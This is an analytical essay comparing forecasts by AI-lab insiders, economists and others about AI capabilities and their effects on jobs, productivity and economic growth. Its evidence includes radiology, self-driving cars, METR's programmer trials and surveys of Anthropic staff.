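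Working at Google doesn't explain Hinton's mistake very well, because other people made it too. In September 2016 two doctors, Ziad Obermeyer and Ezekiel Emanuel, predicted in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that machine learning would displace much of radiologists' work. Emanuel had helped design the Affordable Care Act, so he must have known how slowly American hospitals change. Curtis Langlotz, a Stanford radiologist who works on AI and so knew both the software and the job, did better. He expected radiologists who used AI to replace those who didn't, but he didn't expect AI to replace radiologists.

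### Driverless cars

Andrej Karpathy, who later ran Tesla's AI team, has described a half-hour ride around Palo Alto in one of Google's self-driving cars in about 2013, during which nobody had to touch the wheel. Google's project, by then a separate company called Waymo, didn't open a service with no driver to the general public until October 2020, in the suburbs of Phoenix.

Most of those seven years went to making the cars reliable. American drivers travel roughly 80 million miles for every road death, so a perfect half-hour drive is almost no evidence that a car is safe enough to sell rides in. Ford, Tesla and Waymo all missed their dates mainly because the cars weren't ready, although customers were willing to ride in them. Their errors were therefore mainly about capability, not society's response. Since the same technical problem delayed all three companies, their missed dates are closer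 to one error than to three independent ones.

Once Waymo's cars worked, people adopted them quickly. Waymo gave about 50,000 paid rides a week in May 2024, and Fortune reported in November 2026 that Waymo was giving more than ten times as many, over half a million a week, all on city streets. But in 2018 Waymo had envisaged a million trips a day for about 2022. The 2026 figure is only about 7% of that, so Waymo badly overestimated how fast it would expand.

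Brooks erred in the other direction. The date he forecast was at least seven years too late, if a car still counts as driverless when staff can advise it remotely after it gets stuck. The economists Frank Levy and Richard Murnane had also been too sceptical. Their 2004 book *The New Division of Labor* gave turning left across oncoming traffic as an example of something that would be very hard to program a computer to do, but Google's test cars were driving themselves through city traffic by 2010.

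### Agents, code and entry-level jobs

Altman wrote in a January 2025 blog post that the first AI agents "may" join the workforce that year and change what companies produce. Agents did join the workforce, at least in software, where coding agents became common during 2025. But they did not widely change what companies produce, judging by the executives whom Yotzov and colleagues surveyed. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and persistent critic of the AI companies, forecast at about the same time that companies would hype agents all year but that agents would be unreliable outside narrow uses. His forecast was better, although coding turned out to be a larger use than "narrow" suggests.

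Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, on 10 March 2025 that he expected AI to be writing 90% of code in three to six months, and that in twelve months it might be writing "essentially all" of it. He didn't say whose code he meant. In October 2025 he said that the 90% forecast had come true at Anthropic and at some of its customers. Outside such firms the share was much lower. METR (2026) estimated in February 2026 that Anthropic's coding agent made about 4% of the changes to code on GitHub, the website where many programmers store their work. The total share written by AI was higher, because other companies' tools wrote some of the rest and programmers also submit AI-written code under their own names, but it is very unlikely to have reached 90%.

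The forecast has aged well inside Anthropic. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, used the company's report that its staff each added eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024, with very little of it written by hand. He then asked how much more research this represented. In the simplest version of his model:

research output = code^*b* × other work^(1−*b*)

Here *b* is the share of time researchers spent coding before AI. If *b* is 0.5 and AI helps only with coding, eight times as much code makes a researcher 8^0.5, or about 2.8, times as productive. Progress also depends on computing power, which AI-written code doesn't supply. Kwa uses a formula from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt to estimate that researchers who are 2.8 times as productive make a lab's overall progress only about 1.8 times as fast.

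The 2.8 figure may be too high. It falls to about two if AI uses nearly twice as many lines as a person to do the same thing, as METR's early trial tentatively suggested. Kwa's best guess is 2.5, and some colleagues at METR disagree with the whole approach. But the calculation shows how a forecast about code can be almost exactly right in one company and still be a poor guide to the effects. When Amodei said in March 2025 that AI would soon write all the code, he added in the same answer that programmers would still have to decide what to build. Someone who heard only the forecast might have expected programmers to disappear.

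Two months later Amodei told Axios that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and raise unemployment to between 10% and 20% within one to five years. The one-year mark has passed, but the five-year mark is in May 2030, so the forecast is still open. Even the low end of his range would require a large rise in unemployment. Going from 4.2% to 10% would put roughly ten million more Americans out of work, in a labour force of about 170 million. Since the Second World War, American unemployment has reached 10% only in the early 1980s, briefly in 2009 and at the start of the pandemic.

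The part of the forecast about entry-level jobs may never be clearly judged right or wrong, because no official series counts entry-level white-collar jobs. The payroll data on young workers in occupations exposed to AI are probably the closest substitute.

Amodei has also changed the emphasis of the forecast several times. Lichtenberg reports that in January 2026 Amodei called AI a "general labor substitute for humans". In May he suggested that if AI automated 90% of a job, people would concentrate on the other 10% and produce about ten times as much. In June he warned that lasting job losses might be inherent in the technology. It is fair to judge him by the version with numbers and dates, but the later versions suggest that he is less sure of it than headlines about a "white-collar bloodbath" imply.

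### Cautious insiders and deliberate warnings

Insiders don't always predict upheaval. At Davos in January 2024, Altman said that AGI might come fairly soon but would change the world and jobs much less than people thought. A year later he published the line about agents joining the workforce. Someone collecting overconfident insider forecasts would include the second statement but probably never find the first.

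McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics, is the clearest recent example of a cautious insider. "I don't expect unemployment to be noticeably higher a year from now", he wrote in July 2026, adding "at least not because of AI". That qualification could make his forecast hard to score, because if unemployment rises in a recession while firms are also adopting AI, economists will argue about which caused it. McCrory would also deserve only modest credit for being right, since AI hadn't noticeably raised unemployment in the previous year either, and assuming no change would give the same forecast. His forecast doesn't flatly contradict Amodei's, which covers a period ending almost three years later. McCrory accepts that if AI starts to automate innovation itself, standard economic models allow for much more extreme outcomes.

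Journalists have more reason to repeat a forecast of disaster than a forecast that not much will happen, and they tend to remove the hedges. Radiology Business gives only Hinton's five-year deadline. AuntMinnie says he predicted that AI would do everything radiologists do within five years, a much bolder claim than he made. Altman's "may" and Amodei's "could" are easy to lose in the same way. Neither man gave a probability, so a miss is hard to interpret.

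Some forecasters are also trying to change the outcome. Amodei told Axios that companies and governments should stop "sugarcoating" the danger to jobs, and he has since called for wage insurance and a universal basic income. If governments acted on his warning and unemployment stayed at 5%, that wouldn't show he had been wrong. He could make his forecast easier to judge by predicting unemployment both if governments do nothing and if they adopt his policies. Cynics point out that warning about how many jobs a product could replace also advertises the product.

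Hinton's advice could also have changed the outcome, but in a way that would have made his forecast look more wrong. In a survey of Canadian medical students published in 2019, about one in six of those who would otherwise have made radiology their first choice had ruled it out because of anxiety about AI. Fewer trainees now means fewer radiologists in ten years, which worsens the shortage if software doesn't replace them. Training takes so long that a doctor who was a third-year undergraduate when Hinton made the prediction was still in training when writing about it in The New Republic in 2024.

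Studies that collected everyone's forecasts before anyone knew the answer avoid selective quotation. Few of them cover AI's effects, and those few don't all show the same bias.

### Revenue and public concern in 2025

The AI Digest survey, whose respondents forecast benchmark scores well, also asked them to forecast two measures of AI's wider impact at the end of 2025. The first was the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, meaning their current rate of revenue scaled up to a full year. The second was the share of Americans who would name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem. Epoch AI reports the results.

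| Question | Value the survey gave | Median forecast | Outcome | Signed error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annualised revenue of three AI companies | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | −$14.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the top problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% | +1.4 points |

The forecast for revenue was barely half the true figure. Part of the error came from the starting value, which used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. By the end of that year, the three companies' revenue was about $6.4 billion. Many respondents reasoned that revenue would double or triple. Tripling the correct starting value would have given $19.2 billion, which is still more than a third too low, because revenue grew to about 4.8 times that value.

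Respondents might also have confused annualised revenue with total revenue for the year, which is lower when a company is growing. Epoch AI doubts this explains much. Nine of the 33 people who explained their answers clearly meant annualised revenue, and only two clearly meant the yearly total.

This result counts against the strong version of the claim. Although the respondents were optimistic about AI progress, they expected customers to start paying later than customers actually did. In terms of the law-firm example, their capability error was close to zero and their lag error was positive, whereas the insider's lag error was negative.

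The respondents were close observers, but the companies also underestimated their own revenue. The New York Times reported in September 2024 that OpenAI expected revenue of $11.6 billion in 2025, and it took in about $13 billion. In early 2025 Anthropic reportedly told investors to expect $2.2 billion that year, or $3.7 billion if things went very well. Its actual revenue exceeded both figures. The companies' forecasts were too low even though they were made for investors, which gave both companies reason to be optimistic. Anthropic's growth has since sped up, and in April 2026 it announced that its annualised revenue had passed $30 billion. A year and a half earlier, the median respondent had expected the three companies together to reach about half that by the end of 2025.

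Revenue is an early effect, though. A company that buys an AI tool adds to the seller's revenue whether or not the tool makes its staff more productive. Even if the strong claim is false about sales, it could still be true about jobs, productivity or institutions, which change later.

The forecasts of public concern were wrong in the way the strong claim predicts. The median forecast was that 2% of people in a poll of 1,000 would name technology as the country's main problem, but about 0.6% did. Some of those who forecast more than 5% thought that job losses and fears about safety would draw public attention in 2025. The same forecasters, answering for the same date, expected too little revenue and too much concern. Discounting everything they said about AI's effects would have made the concern forecast more accurate and the revenue forecast less accurate.

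The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its risk ratings for its own models. Respondents gave a 30% chance that it would raise its rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks from medium to high, and it did. This was closer to a capability forecast than an impact forecast, since the rating describes what a model could help someone do. Their estimate was too low partly because they didn't expect AI to give much practical help to people with only basic training in biology.

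### A trial of AI coding tools

METR's trial of programmers in early 2025 is the best test of whether economists forecast AI's practical effects better than AI experts do. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes how METR recruited 16 programmers who had worked on their large, established open-source projects for five years on average. Each programmer listed real tasks, such as fixing bugs, and estimated how long each task would take with and without AI. METR then randomly chose the tasks on which they could use AI. The programmers completed 246 tasks, which took about two hours each.

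METR also asked 34 economists and 54 machine-learning experts to forecast the result. The machine-learning experts included academics and people from frontier AI labs. METR told both groups how the trial worked and which projects it involved, and offered to pay them for accurate forecasts.

The programmers expected AI to cut the time they needed by 24%, the economists expected 39% and the machine-learning experts 38%. Instead, tasks took 19% longer when the programmers could use AI. The economists were out by 58 percentage points and the machine-learning experts by 57. METR didn't report separate results for lab staff, who might have done better or worse than the academics. But the strong claim needs a comparison group that makes better forecasts, and the economists did no better than the machine-learning experts.

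The trial was small, and the true slowdown could plausibly have been anywhere from 2% to 39%. The setting was also hard for AI. The projects averaged over a million lines of code, and the programmers knew them well enough to work fast without help. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions and spent 9% of their time checking and cleaning up its work. In a separate preliminary test, an AI agent working alone could often write the central part of a solution but left out documentation or tests that the projects required. Its work might still have passed a benchmark that checked only whether the code worked.

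The programmers could rank tasks by how useful AI would be, but they greatly overestimated its usefulness on all of them. AI didn't slow them down on the tasks where they expected the largest savings, and the slowdown grew as the expected savings shrank.

The forecasts now look premature, because AI tools have since improved. METR began a second experiment in August 2025 with ten of the original programmers and 47 new ones. The original group now took 18% less time with AI and the new group 4% less, although neither result ruled out a slowdown. METR thinks both figures are probably too low, because programmers had become unwilling to work without AI. Between 30% and 50% said they held back some tasks in case they had to do them without it. One avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI and twenty without. The experts' forecast that AI would save nearly 40% of programmers'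 time may well have come true for some of them within a year of the first trial.

METR has also compared one AI model with another, which avoids asking anyone to give up AI. In *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to speed up a program for training a model, using either Anthropic's Opus 4.6 or its newer Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight. This was a pilot with one task, which had an unusually clear measure of success.

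According to Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, METR estimates that Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as before, but the figure ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR's researchers analyse the benchmarks. The estimate falls to 1.4 times when they include other labs' models.

People's own estimates tend to be higher than the measurements. In early 2026 METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, who typically said AI let them work three times as fast but made their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. The two figures differ partly because people use AI for tasks they wouldn't otherwise have bothered with, such as building an elaborate chart for a small project. METR's staff, who knew about the 2025 trial, reported the smallest gains of any group. METR also looked closely at seven people who claimed gains of tenfold or more. It could see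 the finished work of two, and concluded both had exaggerated.

The respondents expected AI to make their work 2.5 times as valuable by March 2027. METR hopes to survey them again, but unless it also measures their work, answers that match the forecast would show only that they had correctly predicted their own opinions.

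## Do lab staff expect more economic change than economists do, and why?

Karger and colleagues asked employees of AI companies how fast the American economy would grow up to 2030, and the median answer was 2.5% a year, the same as the economists'. Anthropic instead asked its own staff what AI would be able to do and put their answers into an economic model. The median result was 17.1% growth in 2030. Neither figure can be checked yet, but the difference shows that insiders' apparent views of the economy depend heavily on what they are asked.

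### What Anthropic's staff expect

*The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) compared 1,334 Anthropic staff with 10,980 American adults, all surveyed in August 2026. Respondents said when they thought AI would match a skilled professional at each of eight tasks, from writing an everyday email to making a Nobel-level scientific discovery. The two groups largely agreed about what AI could already do, but disagreed about what it would be able to do in the future and how much time it saves.

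The averages and growth rates in the table come from PyTorchKR's *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), a summary on a Korean developers' forum.

| Answer | Anthropic staff | US public |
|---|---|---|
| AI will be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 | 91% | 39% |
| With AI, a task takes a quarter of the time or less (for the public, only people who use AI at work) | 59% | 26% |
| AI will be able to do at least 80% of my current work by 2030 | Over half | 5% |
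| Average share of own working time that AI could cover by 2030 | 75% | 28% |
| Median growth in 2030 implied by Anthropic's model | 17.1% | 5.4% |

Part of the gap in answers about people's own work comes from the kinds of jobs they have. Almost everyone at Anthropic has a desk job, while the American workforce includes plumbers and care assistants. But this difference can't explain most of the gap. Anthropic's economists count about 62% of American workers as knowledge workers. Even if all the others had answered 0%, an overall average of 28% would mean that knowledge workers averaged about 45%, still far below the staff's 75%.

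Anthropic surveyed only its own staff. The survey covered every department, but Anthropic didn't weight the answers, and they may not resemble those of staff at OpenAI or Google. The public sample came from an online panel that people choose to join, and Sacher and colleagues weighted the sample to match the adult population. Depending on the question, 12% to 21% of the public respondents said they didn't know, and the analysis left them out. Staff could skip a question but had no "don't know" option, so some may have guessed where a member of the public would have said they didn't know.

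The public's answers were fairly stable. When the polling company repeated the survey with 7,613 adults in September, the median answers implied growth of 5.6%. The share expecting a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 rose from 39% to 44%.

### How survey answers became a growth rate

Nobody asked the staff about economic growth. The 17.1% figure comes from a model that the same five economists describe in a separate paper, *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026). One of the five is Peter McCrory, who made the cautious forecast about unemployment in July.

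The model treats the economy as a vast number of tasks, such as reviewing a contract, each of which people perform many times. It assumes that AI can take over or speed up only knowledge work. Running the model requires estimates of which tasks AI will be able to do, how widely people will use it, how much it will do on its own, how much time it will save, and how long displaced workers will take to find new jobs. The survey asked about all five.

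Moderate differences in these answers can combine to produce large differences in predicted growth, as a simplified example shows. Suppose 30 of every 100 hours worked go on tasks that AI can do, and people use AI for half of them. If AI halves the time those tasks take, the same output needs 92.5 hours, and productivity rises by about 8%. If AI cuts the time to a quarter, productivity rises by about 13%. If people also use AI for all of those tasks, productivity rises by 29%.

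The actual model implies less growth than this, because the tasks AI can't do act as bottlenecks. But it combines optimistic answers in a similar way, and PyTorchKR reports that beliefs about time saved contributed most to the gap between the growth implied by staff's answers and by the public's.

Korinek and colleagues also built three scenarios of their own. The shares of tasks in the table come from Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026), and the other columns from the company's interactive version of the model, Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*

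| Scenario for 2030 | Share of all tasks using AI | GDP compared with no AI | Workers' share of income (now about 60%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modest | 4% | +1.6% | 59.4% |
| Substantial | 12% | +8.3% | 56.1% |
| Extreme | Nearly a third | +32.4% | 45.2% |

In the extreme scenario, growth reaches 15% a year by 2030 and nearly one in five knowledge workers is unemployed. The median staff member's answers imply even faster growth. About 10% of the public gave answers in line with the scenario. Anthropic thinks it would probably require self-improving AI and rapid adoption, and some economists who reviewed the model thought the scenario was better read as a thought experiment.

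Anthropic's staff did not forecast growth of 17.1%. Korinek and colleagues attach no probabilities to their scenarios and say the scenarios aren't predictions. Their model leaves out policy responses, business cycles and financial crises. A researcher could expect AI to do three quarters of her job by 2030 and also expect a recession, or a law that slows AI down, but she had no way to say so in the survey.

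Staff may also have been thinking of their own workplace, but the model applies their answers to insurers and hospitals. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August, AI agents there were working six hours for every hour an employee worked. People also tend to overstate how much time AI saves them, as METR found with programmers in 2025, so the answers that most affect the result are among the least reliable.

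### What economists and AI experts say when asked about growth

Between October 2025 and February 2026, Karger and colleagues asked 69 economists, 27 AI industry professionals, 25 AI policy professionals, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public to forecast economic growth. Respondents first made a forecast given everything they believed, then made forecasts that assumed each of three scenarios of AI progress by 2030. The survey took about eight hours on average, and the researchers paid the experts $100 an hour.

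In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant that can do half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person a day. In the moderate scenario, it can do almost all such jobs that take five days, and driverless taxis can go anywhere a human driver can. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks. It outperforms every freelance programmer, paralegal and customer service agent, and robots can help in any home or factory. An ability counted only if AI could do the task as cheaply and reliably as a person. Respondents were to treat the scenarios as describing what AI could do, whether or not anyone was using it.

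The table gives each group's average probability of moderate or rapid progress and its median forecasts of average annual growth over the five years before 2030 and before 2050.

| Group | Moderate or rapid progress | Growth to 2030 | Growth to 2030 if rapid | Growth to 2050 | Growth to 2050 if rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 61% | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| AI experts | 62% | 2.5% | 3.7% | 3.0% | 5.3% |
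| Superforecasters | 55% | 2.5% | 3.7% | 2.5% | 4.0% |
| Public | 59% | 2.4% | 3.5% | 2.8% | 4.5% |

The AI experts and the economists gave almost the same odds of fast progress and the same growth forecast to 2030, but they differed about the long run. After twenty years of 5.3% annual growth, an economy would be about 40% larger than the same economy growing at 3.5%.

The "AI experts" in these results include both industry and policy professionals, so almost half are outsiders who work at think tanks and similar organisations. Some of the industry group came from well-funded start-ups rather than the companies that build frontier models. Only the 2.5% figure for 2030 covers company employees alone. The 5.3% figure is therefore weak evidence about insiders, though it is in the expected direction.

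The sample is also small. Karger and colleagues invited 4,866 experts, and about 3% finished the survey. People willing to spend a working day on a survey about AI and the economy may have unusual views on both. The economists who finished were younger and more often European than those invited, which the researchers corrected for by reweighting. Only two of these economists belonged to the group of famous economists that included Nobel prize winners.

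Economists gave several reasons for expecting ordinary economic growth despite fast AI progress, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of work by Karger and colleagues. They noted that electricity and computers took decades to raise productivity. They expected an ageing population, lower immigration and trade wars to cancel out some of AI's benefits, and shortages of chips and power to limit the rest. Some pointed out that no developed economy had sustained double-digit growth.

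These reasons work well for 2030, because firms would hardly have had time to respond if AI overtook people at most tasks in 2029. They work less well for 2050, when a median of 3.5% would mean that the American economy was growing about as fast as it did in the 1990s, twenty years after robots could work in any factory. American factories took about forty years to get the full benefit of electric motors, so this is possible, but it requires either a similarly long lag or bottlenecks that very capable AI can't remove.

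The economists did expect large effects on work in that scenario. Their median forecast was that 55% of adults would be working or looking for work by 2050, down from about 62% now. They attributed roughly half of the fall, or about ten million jobs, to AI.

### Do people disagree about AI or about the economy?

Karger and colleagues used the scenarios to test an argument by Tom Cunningham, an economist who has worked at OpenAI and METR. He argued in 2025 that forecasters mostly agree about how very capable AI would affect the economy, but disagree about whether such AI is coming. Daron Acemoglu, one of the best-known sceptics, calculates that AI will add about 0.07 percentage points a year to productivity growth. Other economists have models that produce explosive growth. They use much the same theory as Acemoglu, but he applies it to AI that can profitably do few tasks, while they apply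 it to AI that can do nearly all of them.

A growth forecast combines both kinds of belief. Roughly:

expected growth = sum over scenarios of (probability of the scenario × growth in that scenario)

Two forecasters can disagree about how likely rapid AI progress is or about how much it would affect growth. Suppose both expect growth of 4% if AI progress is rapid and 2% otherwise, but one gives rapid progress a 50% chance and the other 10%. Their forecasts are 3.0% and 2.2%, and they differ only because the forecasters disagree about capabilities. Now suppose both give rapid progress a 20% chance and expect 2% growth without it, but one expects 12% growth with it and the other 3%. Disagreement about AI's effect on the economy then accounts for the whole gap between their forecasts of 4.0% and 2.2%.

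Using a variance decomposition, Karger and colleagues found that experts' disagreement about the long-run economy came mainly from differing views on the effects of highly capable AI, rather than on how fast AI will progress. The published medians make this plausible. An economist who became certain of rapid progress, but otherwise agreed with the median, would raise her 2050 growth forecast by about one percentage point. But the typical economist's 80% range for growth under rapid progress ran from 1% to 7%.

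Cunningham could reply that the scenarios fix what AI can do in 2030 but leave the next twenty years open. If one economist imagines AI staying at its 2030 level and another imagines it becoming vastly better by 2050, they disagree about capabilities, but the decomposition would count this as a disagreement about the economy. The "rapid" scenario also has no upper limit, so two people might picture very different AI even in 2030. The result is therefore less convincing for 2050 than it first looks.

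The second part also includes disagreement about the lag. Respondents who expect hospitals and courts to hold AI back for decades forecast low growth even in the rapid scenario. Many experts may disagree only about how long firms will take to change, so the decomposition doesn't show that they have different theories of growth.

Anthropic's survey gives Cunningham some support. Among both staff and the public, people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, and Sacher and colleagues found the link about equally strong in the two groups. They concluded that the groups don't seem to have different theories of the labour market. Staff expect more disruption mainly because they expect more capable AI.

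That conclusion goes a little beyond the evidence. Someone who is gloomy about AI may answer both questions gloomily without having a theory that connects them. And the answers about time saved, which contributed most to the gap in implied growth, are partly about the economy. For example, the time a lawyer saves depends on how good the model is and also on whether her firm gives it access to the client's files.

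The two studies are compatible because they explain different gaps. Anthropic compared the average insider with the average American. Karger and colleagues compared individual experts and found that differences between groups were small compared with the differences within them. Views about capabilities could explain most of why Anthropic's staff differ from the public, while economists who roughly agree about capabilities still disagree about lags and bottlenecks.

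### From 2.5% to 17.1%

The two headline figures are much closer when they cover the same years. Karger and colleagues asked for average growth from 2025 to 2029. Anthropic's figure is for 2030 alone, the last and fastest-growing year in the model. Korinek and colleagues don't publish yearly growth in their summary of the extreme scenario, but they say the scenarios diverge almost entirely after 2027. Growth of 4% in 2027, 8% in 2028, 12% in 2029 and 15% in 2030 would roughly fit their total. On that path, growth from 2025 to 2029 would average between 5% and 6%. The gap between someone who believes the extreme scenario and a typical economist would then shrink from 12 percentage points to about 3.

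The rest probably has more to do with the model than with the date or the people. AI improved very quickly in the year after Karger and colleagues began their survey. METR's measure of 27 hours in November 2026 is more than three working days, so the programming part of the slow scenario for 2030 may already have come true, although METR's tasks are tidier than freelance jobs. Economists had given the slow scenario a 39% chance of being the best match for 2030, and they might give it less now. But this would hardly change their growth forecasts. Even if they were certain of rapid progress, their median forecast for 2030 would be only 3.3%, and the AI experts' would be 3.7%.

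Most people's expectations also seem not to have moved much. EconoTimes' *Clark Says AI Could Lift U.S. GDP to $44 Trillion by 2030* (2026) reported in October that about 80% of each group in a Forecasting Research Institute study thought the world would change little between 2026 and the end of 2030. This is only a rough guide, because people may differ about how much change counts as little.

Anthropic's staff may also be more optimistic about AI than the people at other companies who answered the earlier survey, and no one has asked both groups the same questions. But Karger's AI experts forecast growth of 3.7% to 2030 in a scenario where AI is better than people at most tasks, including physical ones. Anthropic's model produces faster growth from AI that does no physical work. The experts seem to assume firms will respond slowly, while the model's adoption speed comes from the survey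 answers.

It also matters that one study asked for a total and the other built a total from its parts. Katja Grace and colleagues found a similar, very large effect among AI researchers in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), which surveyed 2,778 of them in late 2023. They asked some researchers when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and the combined forecast gave this a 50% chance by 2047. They asked others the same question about every occupation, and the combined forecast reached 50% only in 2116.

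An occupation is made up of tasks, so a machine that can do every task can do every occupation. The forecast date for automating every occupation therefore shouldn't be later than the date for automating every task, but it was 69 years later. Slow adoption can't explain the gap, because both questions asked when automation would be feasible. The gap was even larger in the group's 2016 survey, with dates of about 2061 for tasks and 2138 for occupations.

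The order of the questions may be part of the reason. Researchers who were asked about occupations began by giving dates for particular jobs, such as truck driver and surgeon, and then named a job that would be among the last to be automated, which would have reminded them of difficult cases. The word "task" perhaps suggests something short and well defined, like an item on a benchmark. Whatever the reason, experts who think about AI one task at a time predict much faster change than experts who think about whole jobs. Anthropic's survey asked about tasks and shares of work, so any optimism from this way of thinking would have entered the model with the answers.

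Karger and colleagues' medians could instead understate the growth that forecasters expect on average. Someone who thinks there is a 14% chance of 15% growth, and otherwise expects 2.3%, would give a median close to 2.3%, although her average expectation is about 4%. Some of the AI experts did take high growth rates seriously. When the researchers pooled everyone's forecasts for the rapid scenario, the top tenth of the AI experts' distribution reached 10%, the limit the researchers had set to stop extreme answers from dominating the results.

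### Can an economy grow by 17% a year?

Fortune's *Anthropic's new research maps three wildly different futures for the AI economy* (2026) reports that the economists Ben Moll and Alex Imas have dismissed predictions of double-digit growth in the next decade. They calculate that for people to be "10 times richer in 15 years", growth would have to be 16.6% a year. Neither dismisses AI itself. Moll commented on a draft of Anthropic's model, and Imas, who blogs as aleximas, wrote in March that AI was beginning to show up in the productivity figures.

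The calculation is useful because few people have an intuition for compound growth. Without it, "ten times richer" sounds like an ordinary boast about the future. China's growth averaged only about 10% a year during its three fastest decades, when it could copy technology and move hundreds of millions of people off farms. The last ten-year period in which US growth averaged more than 3.5% a year was 1992 to 2001.

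The staff's implied 17.1% growth is for only one year. The American economy grew that fast in each year from 1941 to 1943, but it had factories and workers left idle by the Depression, and a government that would buy all the weapons they could make. A short burst of growth is easier to believe than fifteen years of it, though Moll and Imas's objection applies to both if the burst comes by 2030.

The main argument on the other side comes from growth theory. *Economic Growth Under Transformative AI*, by Philip Trammell and Anton Korinek, reviews what would happen if machines could do essentially all work. Today an economy can build more machines but can't quickly produce more workers to run them, so each extra machine adds less output than the last. If machines could run themselves and build more machines, that limit would disappear and growth would rise dramatically. On this view, the absence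 of double-digit growth in rich countries is only weak evidence against this prediction, because none of them has had such machines.

This argument is a good reply to anyone who thinks double-digit growth is impossible in principle, but a poor defence of 17.1% by 2030, because it depends on machines that can build more machines, and Anthropic's model has no advanced robots. Faster science adds little growth in the model either. Even in the extreme scenario, AI's effect on research raises labour productivity by well under 1% by 2030, since researchers still have to run physical experiments. Korinek and colleagues say this estimate is probably too low. In the current model, nearly all of the extra growth has to come from offices doing existing knowledge work much faster, with firms reorganising quickly enough to use the result.

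Trammell is also a coauthor of the Karger study, and Korinek helped build Anthropic's model, so two economists who agree on what full automation would do to growth each worked on one of the studies that seem so far apart. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, is similarly careful to make his forecast conditional. He argued in October that American GDP could reach $44 trillion by 2030, almost exactly the total in the extreme scenario, but only under what EconoTimes describes as "singularity-like conditions", a qualification the headline left out.

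## Why might working near a lab help one forecast and hurt the other?

Lab staff get quick feedback on their models and almost none on how hospitals or law firms respond to those models. They see how much AI speeds up a task, but not what holds up the rest of the job. They work in unusual workplaces, and many gain from bold forecasts. Any of these could explain why insiders might forecast capabilities well and social impact badly. But each would lead to different mistakes, so resolved forecasts can help show which explanations are right.

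### Practice and feedback

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman studied errors in expert judgement, while his fellow psychologist Gary Klein studied people with good instincts, such as fire commanders who sense that a building is about to collapse. When they compared their views in 2009, they found that they mostly agreed. Their paper *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* gives two conditions for trusting an expert's intuition. The surroundings must be regular enough to contain reliable clues, and the expert must have had enough practice, with feedback, to learn them.

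Some nurses in intensive care for newborns can spot a dangerous infection before the blood test comes back positive. They meet both conditions, because the early signs are real and they have seen many sick babies. Stock pickers fail the first condition, because if public information could predict a share's price, the price would already reflect it. Confidence can't replace either condition. As a young army psychologist in Israel, Kahneman felt sure he could tell which candidates would do well in officer training, and he stayed sure even after figures from the training school showed that his assessments were almost worthless.

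Forecasting a model's test results meets both conditions fairly well. Labs often train models and test them within days, and results improve in a fairly regular way as computing power increases. When OpenAI announced GPT-4 in March 2023, it reported that it had accurately predicted the model's final loss (a measure of how badly it predicts the next piece of text) using models trained with at most a ten-thousandth as much computing power. A researcher can make many such predictions in a year and soon learn which were wrong.

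Forecasters have much less to learn from when they predict institutional change. Someone who joined a lab when ChatGPT came out has watched one technology spread for four years. The factors that affect adoption also differ between industries. Dentists bought software for its coloured overlay and eye clinics waited for a billing code, but neither fact would help much in predicting what an insurance company will do.

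Professionals can be skilled at some parts of their work and unskilled at others. Kahneman and Klein call this "fractionated expertise", and they think it is normal. Auditors who are good at checking unpaid invoices may be poor at noticing signs of fraud, and weather forecasters predict temperature better than hail. It would be just as normal for an insider to understand benchmarks but not labour markets.

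In Philip Tetlock's long study of political and economic forecasts, experts with an average of 12 years' experience assigned probabilities to three possible outcomes. According to *Expert Political judgment*, a summary of Tetlock's book, they barely did better than if they had given each outcome a one-third chance. Forecasting in their own field made them more confident but hardly more accurate. Experts who applied one big idea to everything did worse than those who drew on many small ones. Someone who derives every effect of AI from the growth of computing power would be in the less accurate group.

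Expertise does sometimes improve long-range forecasts. *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) scored forecasts made in 1988 and 1997 about the following 5, 10 and 25 years. Specialists beat generalists at predicting the spread of nuclear weapons, but not at predicting changes to national borders. *Exploring the limits on Meliorism* gives the 25-year scores on nuclear weapons as 0.97 for specialists and 0.89 for generalists, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 means that forecasters gave every event that happened a higher probability than every event that didn't. The specialists' lead grew with the length of the forecast. Expertise may have helped because a nuclear programme takes years and needs special equipment. AI capabilities are more like a nuclear programme than a border dispute, since they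 depend on data centres that also take years to build.

If a lack of feedback were the whole explanation, insiders' forecasts of social impact would miss in both directions. Economists would have little advantage, because they haven't had much practice forecasting AI's effects either. METR's trial of programmers fits this, since the economists and the machine-learning experts were wrong by almost the same amount. But a lack of feedback doesn't explain why so many of the famous forecasts were too early.

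Kahneman and Klein describe a habit that could explain the direction of the errors. When a question is hard, people often answer an easier one without noticing. Asked to guess the university grades of a student who could read fluently at four, most people choose grades about as impressive as the early reading, although the two are only weakly related. For someone like Hinton, "How good will the software be in ten years?" is easier to answer than "How many radiologists will hospitals employ in ten years?" A forecaster who answers the first question instead of the second will expect jobs to disappear about as fast as the software's test scores rise.

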